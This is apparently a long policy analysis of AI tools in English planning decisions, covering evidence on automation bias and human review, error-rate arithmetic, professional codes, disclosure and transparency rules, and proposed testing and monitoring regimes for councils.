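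After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Those who had the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate, averaged across requirements, and took 26% less time. The table shows the two kinds of correct answer separately.

| Type of defect | Defective cases rejected, alone | With assistant | Sound cases accepted, alone | With assistant |
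|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 79% | 86% | 81% | 91% |
| Should have reduced the sum awarded | 58% | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| Claimant could have corrected it | 88% | 86% | 70% | 82% |

For the most serious defects, both rates improved. For the other two types, one rate rose a good deal and the other slipped slightly.

These figures show that the assistant made the students more accurate. The case for requiring human review depends on reviewers improving the tool's results, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were about 88% accurate and the assistant alone was about 93% accurate. Students using the assistant were also at about 93%, only half a point above the assistant alone. On one requirement, they were three points below it. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed, so reviewers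 would probably add even less to a current version.

Review without AI also missed mistakes. When Worledge and colleagues audited 100 claims that the court had already granted, they found four with defects that should have prevented judgment and 37 that needed correcting first. Supporters of the fourth view ask for this kind of comparison. Still, the students used the assistant for only a few hours, and staff who saw it get things right for months might stop opening the quotes. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

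### What earlier experiments found

Most experiments before 2025 used risk scores or simple ratings. Rystrøm and colleagues warn against applying results from one type of AI system to another. They found that 41% of the public administration papers they reviewed drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support. The older results still show how advice can influence people who believe they are deciding for themselves.

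Green and Chen ran several experiments on risk scores in criminal justice. In Green's summary, advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were poor at judging when to depart from it, and race affected how they used it. In simulated decisions, seeing a score also made people give more weight to risk than to other considerations. An extension tool that reported a precise figure for lost daylight might likewise draw the officer's attention away from privacy or noise.

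Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to assess a teacher whose predicted performance contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over childcare benefits had recently made them more alert to discrimination.

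The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in 2023, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In Italy and Germany, 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. About a third decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that disregarded gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

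Participants followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still changed the results. Participants deciding alone slightly favoured women, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

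So an officer might reject many of the extension tool's recommendations while their decisions overall still shift towards the outcomes it tends to recommend. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the tool. A planning officer whose manager wants decisions in four weeks may feel similar pressure to put the employer's interests first.

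### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose the extension tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Suppose also that officers catch half of the wrong ones but override 2% of the 950 correct ones. The last column shows the results if they catch 90% of the wrong ones instead.

| | No review | Officers catch half | Officers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that stand | 50 | 25 | 5 |
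| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Total wrong decisions | 50 | 44 | 24 |

Officers who catch half the errors prevent only six wrong decisions in 1,000 reviews. If they catch 90%, they prevent 26, which might well be worth the time spent on review.

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that officers catch, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that they override. With *c* at 50% and *f* at 2%, the tool has to be wrong in more than about 3.8% of cases before review helps. If a better version made only 20 mistakes in 1,000, the same officers would miss ten of them and add about 20 of their own, for 30 wrong decisions instead of 20. A council that upgrades its tool therefore can't assume that its old review process still does any good.

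The override rate would not show whether officers catch the tool's mistakes. If they catch 25 of its 50 mistakes but also wrongly override 19 correct recommendations, their 44 overrides look reassuringly close to the number of mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a similar weakness in research that counts how often people switch to the AI's answer. Appropriate reliance requires people to follow helpful advice and reject unhelpful advice, so researchers have to measure both.

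A council would also have to decide how much each kind of error matters. It might accept several unnecessary refusals, which homeowners can appeal, to prevent one approval that permanently darkens a neighbour's kitchen.

Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and two competent officers can lawfully disagree about a design. Worledge and colleagues had three people label each case independently and used the majority answer. A planning authority could similarly ask three senior officers to decide each case independently, without seeing the AI's recommendation. It should probably count a recommendation as wrong only if it rests on a clear fault, such as a missed window or the wrong policy, or if all three officers decided the other way.

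### Ways to improve review

Officers could record a provisional view before they see the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. But it does not remove the AI's influence. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient before seeing a language model's feedback, then changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Many of those changes may have been improvements.

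Quotations from the file are also promising, but general explanations are not. Studies reviewed by Green found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Language models may make this worse, because fluent explanations make advice more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). With a link to the drawing that shows the kitchen window, an officer can check a claim about daylight instead of relying on a polished paragraph. However, in *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted income and reoffending more accurately when an algorithm selected which AI-written analyses they saw. None of these methods helps much with omissions, because a tool cannot quote or explain a document it did not find.

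A council could measure its officers' catch rate directly by planting errors in some of the tool's recommendations and counting how many the officers notice. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray screening. The test would need a fair number of errors. If officers caught 25 out of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, and with 100 out of 200 the range would still be 43% to 57%. There is little evidence on whether planted errors keep planning officers more alert. Councils should use copies of old files for this, because test notices can be released by mistake, as Swale's joke decisions were.

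The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on how the council combines the two opinions. Suppose two officers each catch half of the tool's 50 errors and override 2% of its correct recommendations, and their mistakes are independent.

- If either officer can override the tool, they catch 75% of its errors but overturn about 38 correct recommendations. The total is about 50 wrong decisions, no better than having no review.
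- If both must agree to override, they catch only 25% of the errors but almost never overturn a correct recommendation. The total is about 38.

Two real officers' mistakes would not be independent, since a misleading photograph will probably fool both, especially if they start from the same draft. The second officer should therefore assess the file without seeing the draft or the first officer's opinion. Some American agencies instead require a supervisor to approve overrides of the tool's recommendations. This may reduce needless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the tool easier than overriding it.

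The evidence for workload limits is mostly indirect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* describes an earlier review of aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks more often when they are under mental strain. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight, recommends stable, healthy and fair working conditions for overseers. AI may not give councils more time for checking. The caseworkers in Los Angeles took 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it.

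Who reviews which case also matters. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The algorithm's assignments reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points, apparently because managers had been using their discretion to match cases to analysts. The experiment measured punctuality, not accuracy, but it gives councils reason to be cautious about letting software choose the reviewer.

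Training helps less than policymakers tend to assume when they require it. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Background may matter more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that, on easy identification tasks, the odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower for participants from the US military academy at West Point than for members of the public. The two groups may have differed in many ways, so the result does not show that a course for planning officers would work.

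Teaching officers where a particular tool tends to go wrong might help, but the evidence conflicts. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people without expertise made fairer parole decisions when they saw a chart of the AI's overall bias. But in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic AI still influenced bankers and recruiters who had a warning about bias and a summary of the AI's preferences.

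No remedy for automation bias has been tested well enough on planning officers for a council to rely on it alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A council would therefore have to test its own combination of tool, interface and workload.

### Testing the tool and its reviewers before use

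Green wants to require such trials before an agency can use a tool. Green proposes replacing a general faith in human oversight with "institutional oversight", in which an agency must go through two stages to justify using the tool.

In the first stage, the agency would explain in writing why the tool is suitable. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software became. For the rest, whether people or the tool decided would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is for that task. A trustworthy tool could mostly decide low-discretion cases alone, and Green warns that too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. People would decide alone when a decision needed a lot of discretion and the tool was untrustworthy. They would also decide alone in mixed cases, unless tests showed that the tool improved their decisions.

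The tests would normally start with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and then move to practitioners. Monitoring would continue after adoption, because the way people use a tool can change. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the tool goes into use. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

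For certificates of lawfulness, showing that the extension tool is accurate might be enough. For a two-storey extension, the authority would have to show that officers decide better with the tool than without it. It could test this by giving officers copies of 200 old applications, half with recommendations and half without, and counting both kinds of error. The recommendations would include some that the authority knows are wrong. PlanAssist's published results measure time saved and do not show whether officers decide better.

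Green prefers people to make high-discretion decisions, partly because algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to new circumstances. Language models have weakened that argument and parts of Ponce Solé's. The proposal's demand for tests still holds, since a more persuasive tool may be harder to oversee.

Supporters of the fourth view could object that Green sets a higher standard for software than for officials, whose unaided decisions nobody tests. The objection is reasonable, given what the audit of the California court found. But the experiment with 200 files would correct this imbalance by also measuring how officers perform alone. Councils that share a tool could reduce the cost by sharing most of the testing, though each would still need a smaller local check because results can depend on how an office uses the software.

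### Accountability and the right to be heard

Defenders of review can accept all of this evidence and still want a person to look at each case. Rystrøm and colleagues list several values that public bodies must uphold besides effectiveness. People should receive reasons they can understand and contest, and an identifiable person should be accountable for what the authority does. A neighbour whose letter nobody considered has a grievance even if the extension deserved approval, and the error counts above would not include it.

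This is a good reply, but it supports only some kinds of review, such as review by an officer who reads the letter, can change the result and can explain it to the neighbour. An officer who signs 40 decisions a day serves neither value very well, and is also the person most likely to take the blame. By Green's argument, the managers who chose the tool and set the workload should also answer for the tool's faults.

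Hearing people and catching errors may also need different arrangements. A named officer could deal with objectors while a small team assesses a random sample of files without seeing the AI's recommendations, which could find more faults than routine sign-off does. If the council has consulted nobody on an application for a certificate of lawfulness, there may be no objector to hear, so error rates should be the main factor in deciding whether to require human review, though they should matter less for a contested extension.

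Nobody could fill in the table of errors for the flood-plain tool, because there are too few plans and no agreed right answers. The main reason for councillors to review the tool's list of sites is therefore their duty to hear residents and answer for the choice.

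## What every planning tool must satisfy

All four views would let AI do some of the work, even if only reading and sorting. An officer who decides every application still relies on the policies the tool finds, and a council that automates some approvals relies on the tool far more. Every planning tool should therefore meet some minimum requirements, whether or not a human makes the decision. People disagree about what those requirements should be, and about whether professional codes can enforce them without new law.

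### What planners' and surveyors' institutes require

The Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI), the UK's professional body for planners, has a code of conduct that binds all its members. In *Professional standards and ethical uses of AI, from the RTPI*, Hand explains how the code's general duties apply to AI. Members must not put their names to a report that contradicts their genuine professional opinion. They must stay within their competence, and Hand warns that AI is no substitute for a specialist in flooding or heritage. Managers are also responsible for their team's work, including work by non-members.

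The RTPI's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2023) states that these duties apply whatever a member's employer has agreed to. An officer whose manager expects 40 signatures a day on AI drafts therefore has professional grounds to refuse. The RTPI's *Introduction to professional ethics* (2026) explains that other members, clients and the public can complain about a breach, and the institute can also investigate without a complaint.

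The RTPI's advice on AI is much less strict than its code. In 2025 it published a practice note that leaves members to decide how, when and whether to use AI. Hand promised a new guidance note on ethical use, which does not seem to have come out yet.

Surveyors have had binding rules on AI since 9 March 2026. Pullinger and Rowlands (2025), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, set them out for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS). The rules apply when an AI output has a "material impact" on a surveying service, and a summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report is enough. By that test, PlanAssist's summaries of objections would count as well as its recommendations. A firm that uses AI in this way must:

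- record why AI is the most appropriate tool for the task, after considering the alternatives
- keep a register of its AI systems, with the purpose of each and the date of its next review
- keep a register of the risks and update it at least quarterly
- ask suppliers in writing about training data, known bias and liability
- tell clients in advance when and why it will use AI, and how they can contest that use

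If a supplier doesn't answer, the firm must log the missing information as a risk. That is more sensible than Canada's questionnaire, which gives a department the lowest score for anything it doesn't know.

A named surveyor must also accept responsibility for a written decision on whether an output is reliable. For high volumes of output, the firm may check random samples instead. The extension tool would probably qualify for this exception, but spot checks would not count as meaningful human involvement under the ICO's draft guidance.

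Planners' institutes abroad mostly give advice rather than set requirements. The Planning Institute of Australia published a guidance note on AI in development assessment in February 2025. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Can artificial intelligence improve planning*, the note says that people can trace how a rule-based tool reached its result but may struggle to do so with machine learning. The American Planning Association's *Planning Ethics and Generative AI* tells planners to use AI to improve their judgement, but not to give AI "wholesale authority to make decisions".

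| Document | Whom it binds | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| RTPI code | All RTPI members | Warning, reprimand, suspension or loss of membership |
| RTPI advice on AI, 2025 | Nobody | None |
| RICS standard on AI, 2026 | RICS members and the firms RICS regulates | Disciplinary action, and courts are likely to take the standard into account |
| Planning Institute of Australia's guidance note, 2025 | Nobody | None |

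Of these, only the one for surveyors has binding rules specifically about AI, and RICS does not normally regulate planning authorities as firms.

### Telling the inspector about AI

Disclosure rules have developed faster for people who send documents to planning bodies than for the bodies themselves. AI has made long objections cheap to write. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) describes a service called Objector that produces objection letters and committee speeches for £45, and reports that some schemes now attract thousands of lengthy objections built on similar templates. Duck also cites a barrister's count, up to June 2026, of more than 66 confirmed or suspected cases of AI-invented legal citations in courts and tribunals.

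The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* requires a short statement from anyone who has deliberately used AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, produce a summary or analysis, or create or alter images. The statement must explain what the AI did and what checks the person made, and confirm that they take responsibility for the content. Spellcheckers and formatting tools don't need to be declared. An inspector could order someone who uses AI improperly to pay the other side's costs.

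The guidance applies to planning authorities too. When a homeowner appeals, the council must tell the inspector if it used the extension tool. If the tool summarised the neighbours' letters, the council must also send the originals, because the summary may have left out something the inspector has to consider. This safeguard is good, but it only applies on appeal. If the tool left out an objection and the council approved the extension, the letters would never reach an inspector.

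*How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* (2026), from the Welsh appeals body Planning and Environment Decisions Wales (PEDW), asks people to link to the original source of any information, not to the AI tool that found it. The inspector may reject evidence whose source is unclear, and PEDW will disregard images with undeclared alterations. PEDW also warns that AI tools can change when their suppliers update them, so anyone who reuses AI-written material should check it again.

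Some councils have added their own rules. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* requires applicants to declare any generative AI that created or materially altered part of an application. They must identify the document or image, explain how they used AI, say whether anyone has independently checked the result, and name who is responsible for it. North Norfolk has a separate policy, and Duck thinks such differences create uncertainty for professionals who work in several districts.

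Mid Devon's declaration covers the applicant's use of AI but not the council's. In December 2025 somebody asked Barnet Council, later one of the first three councils to test PlanAssist, whether it would notify applicants if an AI tool assessed their submission. Data protection law would require notification in some cases, but no planning rule seems to. A council that demands a declaration from applicants could reasonably put an equivalent one on the officer's report.

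### Public records of planning tools

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) gives public bodies a standard way to publish information about their AI tools. An ATRS record describes what a tool does, who is responsible for it, how people review its output, and what risks it carries. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, records are mandatory for government departments and many national agencies that serve the public, but only recommended for other public bodies, including councils.

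The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that deal directly with the public or have a "significant influence" on decisions that affect the public, including tools that only assist with a decision and tools that summarise consultation responses for officials. If a department ran the extension tool or PlanAI, it would have to publish a record. The policy excludes models that inform general planning rather than decisions about particular people, and gives flood-risk prediction as an example. The flood-plain tool would therefore probably be exempt, and it is also not on the EU's list.

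Leeds City Council's *Xylo Core*, a planning tool record published in November 2025, describes software that checks applications for missing documents, suggests relevant policies and drafts parts of officers' reports, but does not recommend approval or refusal. Leeds planned a three-month pilot in which about ten officers would each start with one or two householder applications a week. If the pilot went well, the tool would eventually help with every application, including major ones.

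The record is useful because it gives an accuracy figure, which PlanAssist's developers have not done. Initial tests found accuracy of over 85%, and the target is over 99%. But the figure covers several tasks, and the record doesn't include how the testers counted errors. This matters because missing a policy is worse than suggesting an irrelevant one, which an officer can easily dismiss. Leeds also keeps an audit log of what the tool supplied and what the officer kept. It describes this log as proof of human analysis, but the log can't prove that the officer thought about a suggestion before clicking "accept".

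PlanAssist seems to have no record on the government's list, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*. The three councils that first tested it are listed there for other tools: Barnet for a website chatbot, Camden for a system that prioritises rent arrears and Dorset for one that sets care budgets. MHCLG has a record for its *Safer Greener Buildings Building Image Recognition Tool*, which estimates the height of buildings and identifies their wall materials.

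It is unclear whether PlanAssist needs a record. The duty begins at the pilot stage, so it did not apply to the early "alpha" tests in the summer of 2026. The new 12-month phase, with live applications, looks like a pilot. But departments must publish records for tools they use themselves, and councils, not MHCLG, use PlanAssist. MHCLG could therefore argue that it has no duty, and that councils have none either because they aren't departments.

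When Extract was still in research sessions, Digital Land's *A note on the technology* said the tool was exempt because it did not assist a decision with public effect, though the team was working on a voluntary record anyway. The exemption is hard to defend now that councils use the data to check applications. Government policy covers text recognition when errors could affect someone's application, and a tree preservation order with the wrong boundary could easily do that.

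### Eight requirements and how to test them

Together, these codes and disclosure rules suggest eight requirements that seem reasonable for any planning tool. The table's middle column comes from the sources, and the tests illustrate what a council could do with the extension tool.

| Requirement | Closest existing rule | Illustrative test |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purpose | RICS firms must record why AI suits the task | From a test account, try to issue a refusal without an officer. The tool should block it |
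| Accuracy on local policy | RTPI members must base advice on relevant, reliable evidence | Run 100 old local files and count the policies and constraints the tool misses |
| Fairness between areas and groups | RICS firms must assess and record the risk of bias | Change only the applicant's name and compare the recommendations |
| Disclosure | Councils must tell the Planning Inspectorate about AI use in appeals | Ask ten residents to find out from the public file which parts AI drafted |
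| Reasons | RICS firms must explain on request how they judged an output reliable | Remove the fact that a draft gives as its reason and see whether the recommendation changes |
| Contestability | RICS firms must tell clients how to contest the use of AI | Have a volunteer "neighbour" challenge a draft, and check that an officer responds before the decision |
| Named responsibility | A named surveyor must accept responsibility for relying on an output | Pick ten decisions and ask who approved each one, who set up the tool and who can switch it off |
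| Monitoring | RICS firms must sample high-volume outputs and review risks quarterly | Put a faulty version into a test system and see how long staff take to notice |

The accuracy test has to use the council's own files. A tool may apply national policy well and still miss a local design guide, or a direction that removes the right to extend without permission in four particular streets. The underlying data may also be incomplete. According to *Extract evaluation*, by the government's Incubator for AI, England has an estimated 190,000 to 240,000 planning records of the kinds Extract handles, and only 20% to 25% were on the national data site at the time. A council should therefore include files with constraints it knows are missing from the national data, and check whether the tool warns the officer about the gap.

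Small error rates add up within a single application. If an extension involves six policies and the tool finds each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all six in about 38% of cases (0.85⁶). At 99% per policy, it would find all six in 94% of cases. A supplier that quotes accuracy per policy should also have to quote it per application, since the officer needs every relevant policy.

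A fairness test needs a baseline, because a language model may give different answers to the same file. Suppose the council runs 100 files twice without changing anything, and two recommendations change. It then changes only the applicants' names, and nine recommendations change. The seven extra changes would be a reason to investigate. The council should also test how the tool handles objections by rewriting a polished letter as two clumsy lines that make the same point, then checking that the tool's summary still includes it.

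Removing personal details protects privacy but does not guarantee fairness. Leeds plans a later version of Xylo Core that will summarise public comments after software has masked any information about health, religion or politics. Suppose a neighbour writes that illness keeps her indoors and that the kitchen is her only sunny room. The summary might mention lost light but leave out why it matters so much to her. The officer should at least see a flag where the software has masked something, with a link to the original letter.

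The test of reasons is meant to catch explanations that sound right but did not produce the recommendation. If a draft recommends refusal because the extension would darken a kitchen, the council can edit a copy of the drawings to give the kitchen a second, larger window. The recommendation should then change. If the tool still recommends refusal but gives a new objection, the stated reason was probably not the real one. The council should try this only on files where officers agree that light was the sole objection, because otherwise the new objection might be genuine.

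Neighbours need a way to challenge the tool's account of a case before the council decides, because they have no contract to rely on and cannot appeal afterwards. Surveyors, by contrast, owe their duties mostly to their clients, who have a contract and can complain. Publishing the summary of objections a few days before the decision would let neighbours check whether it included theirs. Greater Cambridge already lets people correct summaries of their comments on local plans.

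The people named as responsible should include more than the officer who signs. Duck describes a "liability gap" identified by the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government. In Duck's example, an AI tool drafts a financial appraisal with an error, a planning officer relies on it, and existing law does not make clear who is at fault. A council can narrow the gap by naming the managers who chose the tool, set the workload and approved the data, and by settling the supplier's liability before signing the contract.

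### What to monitor once the tool is running

A tool that passes these tests can still get worse, because suppliers replace models, councils adopt new plans and officers get used to agreeing with it. Most of the checks below have precedents. RICS requires random samples, Canada's 2024 draft had departments record overrides, and Leeds describes regular tests after changes to its tool. The thresholds are illustrative and assume that 15 councils share the extension tool and together handle about 900 householder applications a month.

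| Measure | Investigate if | Suspend recommendations if |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, with approvals and refusals counted separately | Officers override less than half as often as in the first three months | Officers who assess a random sample without seeing the recommendation find seven or more serious errors in 270 files |
| Appeal outcomes | Inspectors overturn clearly more refusals than before | The appeals reveal a fault that affects other cases |
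| Errors by area | One type of area has three times the error rate of the rest | The fault involves a legal constraint, such as a tree order |
| Changes after an update | Any recommendation changes on a fixed set of 200 old files | The new version misses a legal constraint that the old one found |

A falling override rate is ambiguous, so it should only prompt an investigation. The random sample is better evidence. If each council samples 10% of its cases, the 15 councils will together have about 270 files every three months. If the true rate of serious errors is 1%, they would find seven or more files with serious errors only about 2% of the time, so an alarm threshold of seven would rarely cause a false alarm. If the rate rose to 4%, they would reach that threshold about 90% of the time.

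Appeals are a weaker signal, partly because there are few of them. Suppose a council refuses six extensions a month and a fifth of those homeowners appeal, which makes about 14 appeals a year. If inspectors normally overturn 30% of refusals, the council should expect to lose about four, but by chance it would lose seven or more in roughly one year in eleven. The council would learn more from reading each decision letter for signs of a fault than from counting the appeals it lost.

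The councils also need to break errors down by area, as the Phoenix solar permits showed. Suppose that in a year the 15 councils check 1,080 files and find 22 serious errors, or about 2%. That is between five and six a quarter, so the trigger for suspension might never go off. But the errors are concentrated in one type of area:

| | Files checked | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
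| Conservation areas | 160 | 13 | 8% |
| Everywhere else | 920 | 9 | 1% |
| Total | 1,080 | 22 | 2% |

Even allowing for chance, the true rate in conservation areas is probably between 5% and 13%. The councils could switch off recommendations there and keep using the tool elsewhere while somebody finds the cause.

Each update needs its own check because a better model can still make new mistakes. If an update corrects the tool's recommendations on ten of the 200 old files but gets eight wrong that were previously right, accuracy rises by one percentage point. But officers may have learned to watch for the ten old mistakes and will not expect the eight new ones. An officer should read every changed recommendation before the update goes live. When the council adopts a new local plan, it should correct the expected answers and rerun the files. It should also withhold some files from the supplier,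 who might otherwise adjust the tool just to pass the test.

A council can realistically suspend the tool only if it can manage without it. One that has cut its planning staff because assessments take 58% less time may be unable to switch the tool off, however bad the figures are. A council could prepare by having every officer handle a few applications a month without the tool, which would also supply the files for the random sample. The log should record which version of the tool was used on each case, so that the council can find the affected decisions.

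Most of these measures don't work for the flood-plain tool, because it makes too few recommendations for its override rate to be meaningful. A council could instead rerun the tool whenever new flood maps appear and see which sites it would no longer recommend. The council could then reconsider any of those sites where nobody has permission to build yet.

### Whether professional codes are enough

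Professional codes work best on individuals. They give an officer a reason to refuse to sign a bad draft, and they make managers answer for their teams. But an officer doesn't have to join the RTPI to work for a council, and the institute has no power over the council itself or the company that supplies the tool. If it expelled a planner for approving applications for extensions without reading them, the council could give the same tool and the same workload to someone else. Relying on codes alone would also put most of the blame on the person with the least control, as Green warns.

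Making a rule law does not always make it easier to enforce, because a legal duty needs somebody who can enforce it, such as a regulator or a neighbour with the right to go to court. The transparency standard is mandatory for departments, but *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) mentions only one real pressure to comply. Departments that seek approval for certain riskier spending must explain how they will meet the commitment, and answering "no" does not automatically lead to rejection. The American rules had a firm deadline, but several agencies missed it.

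The staff time required is the best argument against detailed legal duties, especially for small councils. If three senior officers each work through 200 old applications at half an hour per application, one round of testing takes 300 hours, more than the 255 hours Extract should save the average council. Fifteen councils sharing the work would spend 20 hours each, plus time for a smaller check on their own policies. The surveyors' standard also reduces work by letting a firm write one standing policy for a repeated use of AI instead of a new assessment each time.

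Councils can also use contracts to share costs and to place duties on suppliers, whom professional codes for planners don't cover. The *Procurement Guidelines for Statutory Planning AI Technologies* (2025) from MAV, the association of councils in Victoria, Australia, cover human oversight, accountability, safety and ethics. A contract could require the supplier to give notice before it changes a model, hand over error logs and pay for retesting. But a neighbour could not enforce these terms, because only the council and the supplier are parties to the contract.

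Codes and guidance are easier to change than statutes. The Planning Inspectorate published its guidance in September 2024 and had revised it by February 2026, after earlier versions left people unsure whether they had to declare a grammar checker. *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (Ward, 2026) reports that the surveyors' standard contains no technical detail and that RICS will review it regularly. Such detail dates quickly. Leeds's record names GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models have overtaken all three. A statute that set accuracy levels for those models would already need amending.

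The law should set a few general duties and leave methods, such as sample sizes and thresholds, to codes and guidance that can change as the tools do. It should require every planning authority to publish a record of each tool, test the tool on local cases before use, tell applicants and neighbours what it did, let both reach an officer before the decision, and stop using the tool when it fails. Voluntary publication rules have had a fair trial and have produced only one record of a tool that helps with planning casework.

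The Law Commission has started a project on automated decisions by public bodies, which could eventually lead to legislation. On the government's timetable, PlanAssist will probably reach most councils before any legislation is passed. But MHCLG is paying for the tool and decides who gets it, so it could make testing, monitoring and a public record conditions of access without waiting for Parliament.
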